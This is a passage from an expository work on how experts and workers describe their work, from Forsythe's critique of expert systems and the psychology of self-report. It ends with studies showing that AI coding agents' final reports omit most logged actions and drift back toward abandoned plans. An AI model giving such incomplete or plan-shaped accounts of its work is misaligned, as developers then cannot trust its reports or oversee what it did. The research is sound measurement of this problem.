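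Her evidence is also hard for others to check because it comes from one person's notes. Researchers could reduce both problems by recording engineers' interviews with experts, in companies as well as universities, and coding them as Vera's team coded the supervisors' activities. They could count how often the engineers asked where and when a statement held, how often the experts volunteered a qualification, and how many of those qualifications reached the program. These counts would show how much the engineers left out. To find out why, researchers would still have to vary the software, the budget or the engineers' training and see whether the counts changed.

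## What accounts of work left out, and whether systems failed because of it

In *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993), Forsythe argued that knowledge engineers described their own work selectively, studied experts' work in the same selective way, and built programs that failed partly as a result. Fieldwork is a good way to learn what people leave out when they talk about their work, but finding out why a program gave a wrong answer takes other evidence as well.

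### What AI researchers counted as work

Forsythe found that AI researchers used the word "work" for only part of what they did all day. They left out social and maintenance activities, according to *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work* (Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues, 2025). Forsythe called these omissions "deletions". They are systematic, in that the same kinds of activity are missing from one account after another, whereas a forgetful person would leave out different things each time.

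In an invented example, an engineer spends an hour helping a new student get a program running, an hour in a meeting about who can use the shared computer, half an hour soothing a doctor who is tired of interviews, and three hours writing code. When her husband asks what she did at work, she says she improved the program's search. Her answer is true, and most people would answer the same way, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know how the laboratory keeps going. It leaves out the other tasks, without which she would soon have no student, no computer time and no expert.

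The engineer may leave a meeting out of her answer to "What did you do at work?" and still know it was part of her job. The question is usually a request for the highlights, and she would probably mention the meeting if her husband asked why she was late. Forsythe's larger argument requires engineers to overlook social and maintenance activities when they study other people's jobs, as well as leave them out when they talk about their own, but a person could do one without the other.

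### From a selective account to the knowledge cliff

System builders said their programs tended to "fall off the knowledge cliff", performing well on the cases they were built for but failing abruptly on cases just outside them. This tendency is also known as brittleness. A lung physiologist who sees something odd in a patient's results may hesitate, repeat the test or ring a colleague, whereas a program like PUFF applies whichever rules match and prints its report.

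Forsythe's explanation can be laid out as four steps:

1. AI researchers leave social and maintenance activities out of their accounts of their own work.
2. They study experts with the same narrow idea of work, so they ask about solving problems and little else.
3. The rules they write therefore contain only part of what the expert relies on.
4. The program fails when a case depends on something in the missing part.

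Forsythe was well placed to observe the first step because she could compare what researchers told her with what she saw them do. She could also observe that engineers asked experts about some things and not others. But the claim that they did so because of how they thought about their own work is an inference from the resemblance between the two habits. Their questions could have been just as narrow if they were short of time or if their software accepted only rules.

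Testing the third step, that the rules left out parts of the expert's work, requires comparing a finished set of rules with what the expert does in a working day. Long fieldwork among engineers shows how they conducted interviews but reveals much less about what their experts did on the wards. The fourth step is that systems failed because of these omissions. The builders themselves reported that programs failed abruptly on problems outside their area of knowledge, and Forsythe inferred that the omissions contributed to those failures.

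Her article cautiously suggests that the cliff is "also" the result of nontechnical factors, among them the builders' tacit assumptions. A library database's summary of *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* attributes the programs' failure in real situations to incomplete representations of expert knowledge, without this caution. An investigator could test the stronger claim by collecting wrong answers from a working system and tracing each one to its source. Some would come from a missing condition that a day with the expert would have revealed, and others from a typing error, a badly chosen weight or a faulty instrument.

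### What the builders blamed

The builders regarded brittleness as a purely technical problem. The usual technical explanation is that a narrow program has only its rules, whose limits often go unstated, while people who meet an unfamiliar case can also draw on general knowledge of bodies, machines and other people.

The way engineers wrote rules made this worse. In *Knowledge Engineering*, a survey of the field's methods, Studer, Benjamins and Fensel describe two faults that researchers found when they analysed rule bases such as MYCIN's. The rules mixed facts about diseases with advice about the order of work, such as considering common causes first, and they lacked adequate justifications. Both faults made a large rule base slow and difficult to maintain, so the method was good enough for small prototypes but did not produce large, reliable systems.

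Suppose the country vet gives the engineer a rule never to use a certain drug on a cow that is giving milk, but leaves out the justification, which is that traces of the drug would get into milk that people drink. If a farmer is already pouring the milk away, the vet can safely break the rule. The program would still rule out the drug, because it has the rule without the justification.

The technical explanation and Forsythe's are compatible because they account for different things. The builders would have said that when the vet's rule about womb infection failed at the large dairy, the program did not detect the error because nothing in it represented the rule's limits. Forsythe's kind of explanation is that the limits were missing because the engineer had never learned what local farmers did before ringing the vet.

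The builders' explanation is better for some cases. Suppose a cattle disease reaches the district for the first time. An engineer who had followed the vet for the previous year would have learned no rules about it, because the vet had never seen it. The vet would notice that the cows weren't responding as they should and ring a laboratory. The engineer might well have seen him do this with other puzzling cases, but to copy him, the program would need a way to recognise that a case is puzzling, and providing one is a technical problem.

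### Evidence from systems in use

The fate of the expert systems industry is poor evidence for either explanation. Gaines consulted a directory, last updated in 1997, of more than 60 software products for building expert systems. By 2000, most of the companies in it had closed, and most of the survivors had moved into online commerce. But Gaines describes how ordinary business software absorbed the techniques, for example as "business rules" that managers write for themselves. He thinks an apparent failure can be a sign of success, because people stop calling a technique artificial intelligence once they understand how it works.

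His example from Eli Lilly's fermentation plant shows how a company could use a program with incomplete knowledge. The program paged the specialist or an assistant when it detected a problem, or a possible problem, in a fermenter. The rules could leave a good deal out as long as the program recognised doubtful cases and someone competent answered the pager. The specialist took early retirement in 1993, as did many of the plant's other experienced staff, which must have made it harder to have someone competent on call.

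A direct test of Forsythe's explanation would compare programs that differed only in how engineers got the knowledge. Two teams could use the same software and work with the same vet, one interviewing him and the other following him on his rounds. The teams would have to spend the same number of hours with him, because a team that spent longer might do better for that reason alone. Both programs would then diagnose cows in another district. If the program built from observation lost much less accuracy there, this would be good evidence that interviews leave out things that matter. If both lost the same amount, the builders' explanation would look stronger.

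Cause is also hard to establish from more recent evidence. Kawakami and colleagues reviewed published accounts of AI in social work, home health care and school teaching in the United States, and drew on their own field research in all three. They think the failures Forsythe described have persisted. In their account, developers underestimate what the workers know, and so build tools that don't suit the job. When the tools fail, the workers' expertise becomes even harder for others to see. For instance, when tutoring programs disappointed, developers and school districts often blamed the teachers' supposed incompetence.

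This adds to Forsythe's four steps, since a failed system can change how people describe the work it was meant to help with. But Kawakami and colleagues chose low-status occupations and did not compare them systematically with others. They also mention that judges and radiologists frequently ignore AI advice that doesn't fit how they make decisions, which low status can't explain but an incomplete picture of the work might.

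### From transferring knowledge to building models

Forsythe and Buchanan tried to improve the second step, the study of the expert. Their 1989 paper, which came from a project on the anthropology of knowledge elicitation, listed pitfalls and offered suggestions and some preliminary conclusions. They argued that anthropology was relevant to knowledge engineering in general. Like an anthropologist in the field, an engineer interviewing a physiologist is a stranger trying to understand an unfamiliar way of life with a limited grasp of the language.

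Training is less likely to correct conceptual mistakes than mistakes in technique. An engineer who believes that the expert's answer is the knowledge itself has to change her idea of what an interview produces, which may be hard if she has to hand in rules at the end of the week.

Studer and colleagues describe a similar shift in the field generally, from transferring existing knowledge, the idea Clancey had come to reject, to building a model. They say this happened partly because much of an expert's skill is tacit.

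The model is meant to solve problems about as well as the expert does, but it need not reproduce the expert's thinking. Studer and colleagues say that any such model is an approximation that engineers have to keep revising. They add that it will usually contain faults because it depends on the engineer's own interpretation, so engineers have to test it against reality.

To build these models, engineers looked for patterns of reasoning they could reuse in other fields. Clancey found one in a number of early expert systems and called it heuristic classification. A program using it works in three stages. It might abstract a temperature of 41°C to "high temperature", match this to a broad class of explanation, such as infection, and then refine the class to a particular disease, such as influenza. An engineer who expects this pattern knows to ask for the readings, the ways of grouping them, the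 broad classes and the diseases within each.

SALT, a tool for building programs that design things, turned such a pattern into a form for the expert to fill in. One entry, from a program for configuring lifts, deals with doors that open from the centre. It calculates the width of the wall on either side of the opening:

(platform width − opening width) / 2

If the platform is 200 cm wide and the opening is 100 cm, 50 cm is left on each side. The entry also gives the condition for using the formula and the reason for it, which is that these doors look best when centred on the platform. SALT's form had a space for the kind of justification that MYCIN's rules had lacked.

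This change answers much of Forsythe's criticism. Engineers who adopt it accept that experts can't say everything they know and that the engineer's interpretation shapes the result, and they no longer claim that the rules describe how the expert thinks. If a program only has to reach conclusions similar to the expert's, an engineer can use an interview answer to build it without deciding whether the answer correctly identifies what the expert relied on.

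The change doesn't settle what to leave out. SALT's form has a place for a formula and a reason, but a lift mechanic who knows that removal men always wedge the doors open may find nowhere to write it. Studer and colleagues still place the hidden knowledge in the expert's skills, whereas Forsythe thought much of it lay in arrangements between people. One of the later methods they describe, CommonKADS, does bring these arrangements into the design, through a separate model of the organisation that covers its units, their functions and the problems in its current procedures. But an engineer who doesn't think of farmers' habits as part of veterinary work could still omit them from this model.

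Clancey (1993), in *The knowledge level reinterpreted*, proposed a bigger change. He wanted knowledge engineers to do more than capture knowledge in a program that technicians deliver to users. They should develop tools that help a community create new knowledge in its everyday practice. This is closer to Forsythe's view, but it makes success harder to measure. PUFF's builders could compare its diagnoses with the physiologist's, but there are no existing answers to compare with knowledge that a community has yet to create.

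### Watching migraine consultations

The migraine project gave Forsythe and Buchanan a chance to use ethnography in designing a system from the start. *An intelligent interactive system for delivering individualized information to patients* (Buchanan, Moore and colleagues, 1995), which Forsythe co-wrote, describes the first phase of the work, at the University of Pittsburgh. The project aimed to improve the exchange of information between doctors and patients, which was very one-sided. In an earlier study of 21 medical conversations, doctors had asked 91 per cent of the 771 questions.

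Fieldworkers spent 70 hours observing consultations at seven neurology sites. They watched 78 patients, 29 of whom had headaches, and recorded 36 of the consultations. Because patients might not tell a doctor everything they wanted to know, the fieldworkers also interviewed four men and eight women with migraine outside the clinic, usually for a little over an hour.

This work overturned two assumptions that the team and the neurologists shared. They had expected patients to want textbook information about the physiology of migraine and the side effects of drugs. They had also expected patients to know little about their condition, so the team had planned a conventional tutoring program. The interviews showed that people with migraine typically knew a great deal about it, but knew different things from the doctors. For example, a woman might know exactly how a morning in bright sunlight affects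 her without knowing which part of her brain is involved.

Patients worried most about whether they had something serious, such as a brain tumour or a stroke. After that, they wanted to know how the illness fitted with what they knew of their own bodies, how it would affect daily life, and why it was happening to them. They were least interested in what a migraine is and how the drugs work. Many never told their doctor that they were afraid of dying. Some said the fear returned during a severe attack, even though they had survived all the earlier ones.

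A conventional interview with an expert would have missed this, because a neurologist asked by an engineer what patients want to know would have given a sincere and mistaken answer. But the neurologists were describing other people's concerns, so their mistake is little evidence of how well they could have described their own reasoning. Correcting the mistake also took interviews as well as observation, because the patients often kept quiet about their fear in the consulting room.

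### How the program wrote its explanations

The program had two main parts. Before seeing the doctor, the patient answered questions on a computer, usually about 50 of a possible 104. The program summarised the answers for the doctor and stored them. After the consultation, the doctor or a nurse entered the diagnosis and prescription, and the second part composed an information sheet for that patient. She could click on words in the sheet to ask further questions, then take a printed copy home.

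The program composed the sheet by working from goals to subgoals, much as STRIPS had done for Shakey, except that its actions were sentences. One goal might be for the patient to believe that her diagnosis was migraine. The program searched a library for a strategy that could achieve this and checked that it suited her. It might then set subgoals, such as telling her the typical symptoms of migraine and pointing out which of them she had reported. When it could achieve a goal simply by informing her of something, it filled in a ready-made sentence.

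The team demonstrated the program with the case of a 36-year-old woman they called Camphor. Fieldworkers had observed her consultation, and the team entered her details from the transcript. Her sheet said that migraine often improves as women get older, especially after the menopause. If she then clicked on "Will I have migraine my whole life?", the program had already pursued the goal of calming this fear, so it chose a longer strategy. It referred to its earlier statement and added that attacks often become less frequent with age in both men and women.

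This is an advance on the photocopier's help system, which kept no such record. But both programs assumed that their plans had worked. The migraine program counted a goal as achieved once it had included the relevant text in its plan, just as PLANEX updated Shakey's position without checking where the robot was. It could not detect whether Camphor had believed the first answer, but it did let her ask again and responded to the second question with a different answer.

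The fieldwork influenced the program's content. The questions in Camphor's menus came from a list of 166 that people with migraine had expressed, and every patient's sheet addressed the fear of tumours and strokes. The library of strategies came partly from explanations that the fieldworkers had heard doctors give. The team used what they called traditional techniques, however, to gather the facts about migraine itself from a medical expert, textbooks and literature written for patients.

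Sixteen people with headaches tried the program. All of them liked it, and 15 said it had told them something new. Twelve learned something they would not have asked their doctor about. But only nine thought the information would help them manage their headaches better, and eight found something in it confusing or inappropriate.

These results show that patients were willing to use the program, but they don't show what the ethnography contributed, because nobody tried a version built without it. The team could have built one fairly easily from the neurologists' original predictions of what patients would want. The 16 users mainly criticized the program for lacking information about the particular drugs they were taking, which the neurologists had at least partly predicted. Anyone may also have made that complaint about a program that had covered their other worries. Buchanan and colleagues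 acknowledge that they had measured patients' impressions and had not yet shown any effect on health.

### Old assumptions in a new program

The 1995 paper concluded that ethnography had informed the design and challenged the designers' assumptions. *New bottles, old wine* (Forsythe 1996) argued that the program still contained hidden cultural assumptions. Both can be true, since a team can give up some assumptions and keep others.

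The makeup of the design team may have influenced which ones they kept. Ferguson, in *Studying Those the Study Us*, a newsletter article recommending Forsythe's collected papers, reports her observation that the team included two physicians but no nurses. The nurses had more contact with patients and more experience teaching them. Ferguson was Forsythe's friend and shared her interest in computing for patients, so he was not a neutral judge, but the membership of a design team is fairly easy to check.

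Camphor's information sheet offers some support for Forsythe's conclusion. It begins with the doctor's diagnosis and a general description of migraine, and doesn't mention tumours and strokes until the second paragraph. A sheet that followed patients' own priorities would have put tumours first. The designers chose this order because they hoped that explaining how the diagnosis accounted for the patient's symptoms would also calm her fear of a tumour.

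The reassurance depends on the doctor being right. The sheet tells Camphor not to worry because she has a diagnosis of migraine and her physical examination was normal. The 1995 paper describes migraine as sometimes difficult to diagnose, yet the program treats the diagnosis as settled and is meant to convince the patient of it. A patient with the wrong diagnosis would receive much the same comfort. The program could hardly do otherwise unless it could question the doctor, but the designers had decided whose word would count before any patient used it.

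The most serious omission Ferguson reports is domestic violence. The fieldworkers' interviews suggested that it was connected with many women's migraines, but the builders left that possibility out. By the time of the 1995 paper, the team had interviewed only eight women, which is enough to show that the subject deserved attention but not how common the connection was or whether violence caused the headaches.

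In this case, fieldworkers on the team had found the information, but the team left it out of the program when deciding what belonged in a medical explanation. More observation would not have prevented this. Forsythe's 1993 explanation, that knowledge went missing because engineers studied the expert too narrowly, therefore does not account for this omission.

The team's reasons are less clear. Forsythe argues that they shared physicians' assumptions about what migraine is. But a team that took violence seriously might also have hesitated to mention it on a sheet that a woman would carry home to the man who was hitting her. Notes of the meetings could help show which explanation is right. If the team was worried about women's safety, they might have discussed a safer way to raise the subject, such as a private question from the doctor, which they would have had little reason to do if they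 thought violence was not a medical matter.

Four members of the team who were not physicians had migraine. In private, they told Forsythe about their pain and fear and about how little medicine had helped them, but in meetings they spoke only as professionals and did not contradict the physicians about what patients know and want to know. Anyone who had only watched the meetings would have concluded that the team agreed, but Forsythe learned from interviewing them that it did not.

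## Controlled experiments on people's explanations of their own behaviour

Forsythe could compare what her colleagues said in meetings with what they told her in private, but she could not tell from either what had shaped the program. A fieldworker usually sees an action once, with all its possible causes present. An experimenter can vary one possible cause, see whether people's behaviour changes, and then check whether they mention that cause when they explain what they did.

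### Stockings, detergent and a swinging cord

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, described real shoppers much like the invented man who took the nearest packet of coffee and then praised its roast. The researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had affected the choice, virtually everyone said no.

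In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to prompt particular answers later. Students who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, were expected to think of Tide when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the prompts doubled the frequency of the intended answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned one as a reason for their answer. They said instead that their mother used Tide, or that they liked the box.

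Those answers are less wrong than they look. If 20 students in 100 say "Tide" with the prompt and 10 say it without, then about half of the 20 would have said it anyway, and "my mother uses Tide" may be the true reason for some of them. The others may have needed both the prompt and a reason like that one, since a prompt can't bring to mind a detergent someone has never heard of. Nisbett and Wilson concede that people may often have been right to think something else mattered more, but the prompt did make a difference, and hardly anyone mentioned it.

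Asking a more pointed question didn't help much. About a third of the students then agreed that the word pairs had probably affected them, but for some answers nobody agreed, and for others the number of people who claimed an influence was more than twice the number the pairs could have influenced.

An older experiment by Maier (1931) shows how such guesses can go wrong. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they had been stuck for several minutes, he casually set one cord moving. They typically solved the problem within 45 seconds by tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even under persistent questioning. Some people had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which he had found to be no help. All of them credited the twirling and denied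 that the moving cord had helped.

### General theories of why people act

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their own actions by judging what would plausibly produce an action of that kind, rather than by remembering what actually produced it. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may just be stating why people in general enjoy parties. If so, an outsider with the same general theories should be able to explain his behaviour as well as he can.

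Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read an application for a job as a counsellor. They varied five details: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether it gave her an excellent academic record, whether she had spilt coffee on the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The women rated the applicant's intelligence, likeability, sympathy and flexibility, then said how each detail had affected their ratings. A second group, who did not see the file, estimated how such details would affect their ratings.

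The researchers measured how well these reports matched the details' actual effects using correlations, which run from 1 (the two rise and fall together perfectly) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (one rises as the other falls). For intelligence, the correlation with the actual effects was 0.94 for the readers' reports and 0.98 for the outsiders' estimates. For the other three ratings, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders did about as badly. The readers were accurate where the common theory was accurate, as when people take a good academic record as a sign of intelligence.

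This is good evidence that people often draw on shared theories, but the correlations compare averages for whole groups. A reader could have correctly reported that the spilt coffee put her off even if the group's average report was wrong. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), a critique of the work, argued that agreement between participants and outsiders was a confounded test, that the review of earlier research was selective, and that the results could reflect what participants thought the experimenter wanted.

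Nisbett and Wilson had themselves acknowledged that some of the shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also admitted choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their studies can't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life. (Their own predictions about what would influence people turned out to be no better than the participants' reports.)

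### Reasons for a choice that nobody made

The stocking study does not show which shoppers were mistaken, because some of those who chose the pair on the right might have chosen it wherever it lay. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a method that could show when an individual's explanation was mistaken. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had rejected, then asked why he or she had chosen it.

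Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time, and no more than 26 per cent when every later detection is included. In most of the other cases they explained a choice they had not made. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as confident, detailed and emotionally engaged as explanations of real choices. Some referred to features that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when the participant had picked a blonde woman, which can't have been the reason for the original choice. Others still fitted the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the face in the participant's hand was solemn.

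Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed the switches but were too polite to say so, although those interviews were also people's accounts of their own behaviour. The effect extends beyond faces. When Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, secretly switched samples of jam and tea, participants detected no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when cinnamon-apple jam was replaced with bitter grapefruit.

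Choice blindness, as the researchers call it, shows that an interviewer can't tell a true explanation from an invented one by how fluent or confident it sounds. A knowledge engineer who reads a slightly garbled rule back to a vet and asks why he works that way might get a convincing reason for something the vet never does. Choice blindness doesn't show that people's explanations of their real choices are false, since the trick gave participants false evidence about what they had chosen.

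### Recovering an expert's weights

Few people have practised choosing between identical stockings, so these results may not apply to a specialist's judgement of familiar cases. Psychologists have studied specialists by asking them how much weight they give each piece of evidence, then calculating the weights from their decisions. Suppose a stockbroker rates four companies' prospects out of 100:

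| Company | Earnings | Debt | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rising | Low | 80 |
| B | Rising | High | 70 |
| C | Falling | Low | 40 |
| D | Falling | High | 30 |

The average rating is 75 for companies with rising earnings and 35 for those with falling earnings, a difference of 40 points. The average is 60 with low debt and 50 with high debt, a difference of 10. Earnings therefore get 40/(40 + 10), or 80 per cent, of the weight, and debt gets 20 per cent. If the broker says he weighs the two equally, he is overstating how much he relies on debt.

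The result depends on the cases as well as the broker. If all four companies had low debt, debt would seem to have no weight, however much he cared about it. If every company with rising earnings also had low debt, nobody could separate the effect of earnings from the effect of debt.

A pair of weights may also misdescribe the broker's ratings. Suppose he had rated B at 80 and D at 20. Debt would then change his rating by 20 points when earnings were falling and not at all when they were rising. "I only worry about debt if earnings are falling" would describe his ratings exactly, and it is close to an if-then rule.

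Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, applied a fuller version of this calculation to two stockbrokers who rated stocks based on 11 factors. Both did a substantial amount of the second kind of reasoning, in which the importance of one factor depends on another. Slovic thought the technique could give experts insight into their own processes, which assumes that they don't already fully understand them.

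In 1971, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed studies that compared the weights people said they gave to different pieces of information with the weights inferred from their judgments. Most of the people studied were stockbrokers and clinical psychologists. Every study found serious discrepancies. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson were more impressed that almost every study also found some agreement, because they had seen so little accurate self-report elsewhere.

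They attributed the agreement to training. A clinician learns that a high score on a test's schizophrenia scale points to serious illness, so she could state its weight before seeing any patients. For the same reason, they expected car mechanics to be reasonably accurate about how they decide between ignition and carburettor trouble. They suggested testing whether a broker knows anything more about himself by asking him what weights another broker uses. If that answer predicts his own ratings as well as his account of his own weights does, he has shown only that he knows the rules of his profession.

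A knowledge engineer might not mind whether the broker found the weight by introspection or remembered it from his training, since this makes little difference to the program as long as the weight is right.

### Reporting a thought and answering "why?"

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon objected that psychologists were condemning several different kinds of report as if they were the same. Simon, who later replied to Suchman with Vera, had long studied problem solving by having people think aloud. He and Ericsson argued that people can reliably report what they are attending to while they work, because it is in short-term memory.

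A woman multiplying 17 by 45 in her head may say "three hundred and fifteen" on the way, because she has to hold that intermediate result in mind. She can't report how she knows that 3 and 4 make 7, because the answer comes straight from long-term memory. Saying her thoughts aloud may slow her down slightly, but Ericsson and Simon held that it doesn't change the course of her thinking. Asking her to explain herself does change it, because she has to attend to things she would otherwise ignore.

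People's reports of how they did a task become less dependable as the question becomes further removed from doing it. Immediately after a short calculation, a person can still remember much of what she attended to. After a long series of calculations, asking "How did you do these?" encourages her to generalise, and she may describe how they ought to be done. Questions about a general method, such as how one hits a golf ball, are the furthest removed because they don't refer to any particular occasion.

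On this account, the participants in Nisbett and Wilson's studies gave wrong explanations because they were asked for information they had never attended to, and so had to infer an answer. Both sides accept that people know what they are attending to, what they intend and what intermediate results they reach, but Nisbett and Wilson deny that knowing these things amounts to observing the process that connects one thought to the next.

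Judging by engineers' and critics' descriptions, knowledge acquisition interviews mostly produced general answers from experts who weren't doing the task at the time. The question "What rules do you use?" is much closer to the question about golf than to a request to think aloud. The vet's "I'd usually be thinking womb infection" summarises many cases, and he said it without a cow in front of him. PUFF's engineers did better by working through actual cases with the physiologist, but whenever they asked for the rule behind a diagnosis, he was again explaining himself.

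Ericsson and Simon mention an interview technique that stays closer to events. Researchers asked pilots returning from combat to recall a time when they had felt acutely disorientated and describe what they had seen, heard or felt that brought it on. An engineer could similarly ask the vet about the last cow he misdiagnosed. She could also have him talk while he examines a cow, and leave her "why" questions until he has finished. Neither method would recover the steps that had become automatic with practice.

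### Choosing a home to rent

More recent experiments have found that people can sometimes report their weights accurately even after a long series of choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to make 100 choices, each between two rental homes. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as its size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Participants then said how much each attribute had mattered to them. The researchers estimated the actual weights by fitting statistical models to each person's choices.

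In two studies of choices between homes, the correlation between the weights a person reported giving to each attribute and the weights recovered from their choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86. In a third study, with choices between films, it averaged 0.57. Around half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. Their average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed as high as 0.80.

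The team then tested whether observers could describe a participant's weights as well as the participant could. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and earned more for a more accurate description. The participants were still more accurate. Their reports explained about twice as much of the variation in the weights as the observers' reports did for homes, and five times as much for films. This meets Nisbett and Wilson's standard for awareness, which was to be more accurate than an observer. Morris and colleagues think introspection is the most likely explanation, but they don't rule out that people drew on private knowledge of their own tastes.

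Their method may explain some of the difference from earlier findings. They criticise research from the 1970s and 1980s for assuming that everyone chooses by adding up attributes with graded weights, when only 40 per cent of their own participants did. The others used shortcuts, such as considering one attribute or weighting all the important ones equally. A researcher who fits the wrong model to someone's choices can mistake an accurate report for an inaccurate one.

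The task also favoured accurate reports in some ways, because the attributes were written out in a table and people were instructed to pay attention to how they were choosing. Even so, individuals' accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and only 35 to 47 per cent correctly identified the whole method they had used, against about 17 per cent expected by guessing.

A student thesis by Farber (2026) reports a much worse result for food choices. Only 12.9 per cent of 471 participants named the attribute that their choices suggested was most important to them, compared with about 11 per cent expected from random guessing among the nine attributes. But each person made only 27 choices. Morris and colleagues found in simulations that they needed about 100 choices in their task to measure one person's weights accurately, so some of the mismatches may come from poor estimates of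 the weights.

### Interviews, observation and the missing factor

These experiments support Forsythe's objection that engineers had nothing to check experts' answers against. People can sincerely give a plausible reason that had no effect, or leave out one that did, and their confidence does not indicate whether their explanation is accurate. Nisbett and Wilson also expected people to overlook the context of a judgement and the influence of things that did not happen. They argued for this more than they tested it, but it is consistent with the example of the vet, who never mentioned the cows that farmers had treated themselves.

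The results give less support to any general claim that people make up their reasons afterwards. Participants in the study of homes explained their choices after making all of them, and many of their explanations correctly identified what the choices had depended on. The observers' results also count against replacing interviews with observation, because observers who saw every choice a participant made were less accurate than the participant about what those choices depended on. However, an ethnographer who spends months with people learns far more about them than those observers could from a record of choices.

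None of the accurate reports shows that experts can give a complete account. Morris and colleagues gave people the nine attributes and asked how much each one mattered, so nobody had to think of an attribute missing from the list. The engineer who interviewed the vet had no such list. An experimenter could have shown the vet descriptions of cows with and without inflamed udders and measured the effect on his diagnosis, but only if someone had first thought to vary whether the udder was inflamed.

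## Coding agents' plans and reports compared with their action logs

Suchman held that people describe an action afterwards as if it had followed the plan, and leave out their improvising. Testing this requires a record of the plan, the action and the later account for the same piece of work. With people, at least one of these is usually missing, as with the cyclist who told her sister "Along the canal" but left no record of her swerves.

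An AI coding agent is a program in which a language model (software trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) does a programming task by opening files, changing them and running commands. It often leaves a plan written before it acts, a log of its actions, and a message telling the developer what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), a preprint from September, tested Suchman's claim on 5,851 coding-agent sessions from *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection to which open-source developers contribute by installing a logging tool.

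### Three records of one session

The stated plan is the set of steps the agent wrote that it would take, in prose or in a task list. The log lists the actions the agent took, which the software around the model records without the model's help. The report is the agent's last message to the developer.

Agents add to their plans as they work. Halfway through a session, an agent may write "Next I'll run the tests", and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted such remarks as part of the plan, along with the earlier task lists. The plan they studied therefore includes some of the agent's revisions, unlike a course drawn on a chart before a voyage.

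A language model picked out the planned steps from the prose and the claims from the report. The researchers checked 50 passages by hand and found that 33 of the 171 steps it had listed were not in the text. They then sorted steps, actions and claims into six types: read, write, execute (running a command or a test), network (fetching something from another computer), orchestrate (managing task lists and helper agents) and other. This turned each record into a list of types they could compare with the other two.

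### Scoring a session

Suppose an agent writes that it will read a settings file, change it and run the tests. It actually reads two files, changes one and downloads a package. It then reports, "I updated the settings and ran the tests."

| Record | Actions |
|---|---|
| Plan | read, write, execute |
| Log | read, read, write, network |
| Report | write, execute |

The scores for plans and reports are based on the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of actions that appears in both lists in the same order, even if other actions come between them. For this plan and log, the LCS is "read, write", which has two actions.

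Divergence measures how far the agent departed from its plan:

Divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / steps in the plan = 1 − 2/3 = 0.33

Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to. The claim about the settings matches one of the four actions, and the claim about the tests matches nothing:

Omission = 1 − actions referred to / actions in the log = 1 − 1/4 = 0.75

The repair index measures whether the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the log:

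Repair = LCS(report, plan) / claims in the report − LCS(report, log) / claims in the report = 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5

Repair scores range from −1 to 1. A positive score means the report is closer to the plan, as expected if the agent described its work as following the plan more closely than it did.

### What the sessions contained

In the 5,115 sessions with a usable report and log, reports referred to about 9 per cent of the agent's actions on average. This figure is low in large part because each claim could match only one action, so "I read all the test files" counted as one match even if there were 20 files. The median report made four claims, which could cover at most 7 per cent of the 59 actions in the median session.

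Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the report implied. On a scale where 1 is a perfect reconstruction of the log, the average score over 5,289 sessions was 0.20 and the median was 0.14. A reader who listed only four actions, all correctly, would score 0.13 on a log of 59, so this score too largely measures how short the reports are.

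*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that depends less on length. It is based on 4,799 questions about what happened in 37 coding tasks, such as which test scripts the agent had created and what each one did. A model answered 92.7 per cent correctly when it read the agents' full records and 52.0 per cent when it read only their reports. Two people examined a sample of the lost information and judged that more than half of it concerned things the agent had mentioned in too little detail. In one report, the agent mentioned a test with a fake database program but not that there were two scripts with different purposes. Since models wrote and graded most of the questions, the exact percentages are less reliable than the size of the gap.

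The agents themselves answered 93.6 per cent of the questions when asked directly. Most of what their reports omitted was therefore unlike tacit knowledge, because a developer could have learned it by asking, but only if they knew there was something to ask about.

In the 2,646 sessions with both a plan and a log, divergence averaged 0.36, and agents abandoned about 28 per cent of their planned steps. Developers were no more likely to change an agent's code later when the agent had departed further from its plan. That fits Suchman's view that departing from plans is an ordinary part of getting work done, although developers also change code for reasons other than mistakes.

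Repair could be calculated only for the 2,327 sessions that had all three records. Median repair was exactly zero, and repair was positive in 39 per cent of these sessions, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the work. But repair tended to rise with divergence, with a Spearman correlation of 0.55 (a value of 1 would mean the sessions came in the same order on both measures). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich concluded that when agents abandon their plans, their reports drift back towards those plans, much as Suchman's theory would predict.

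### How much of the correlation is built in?

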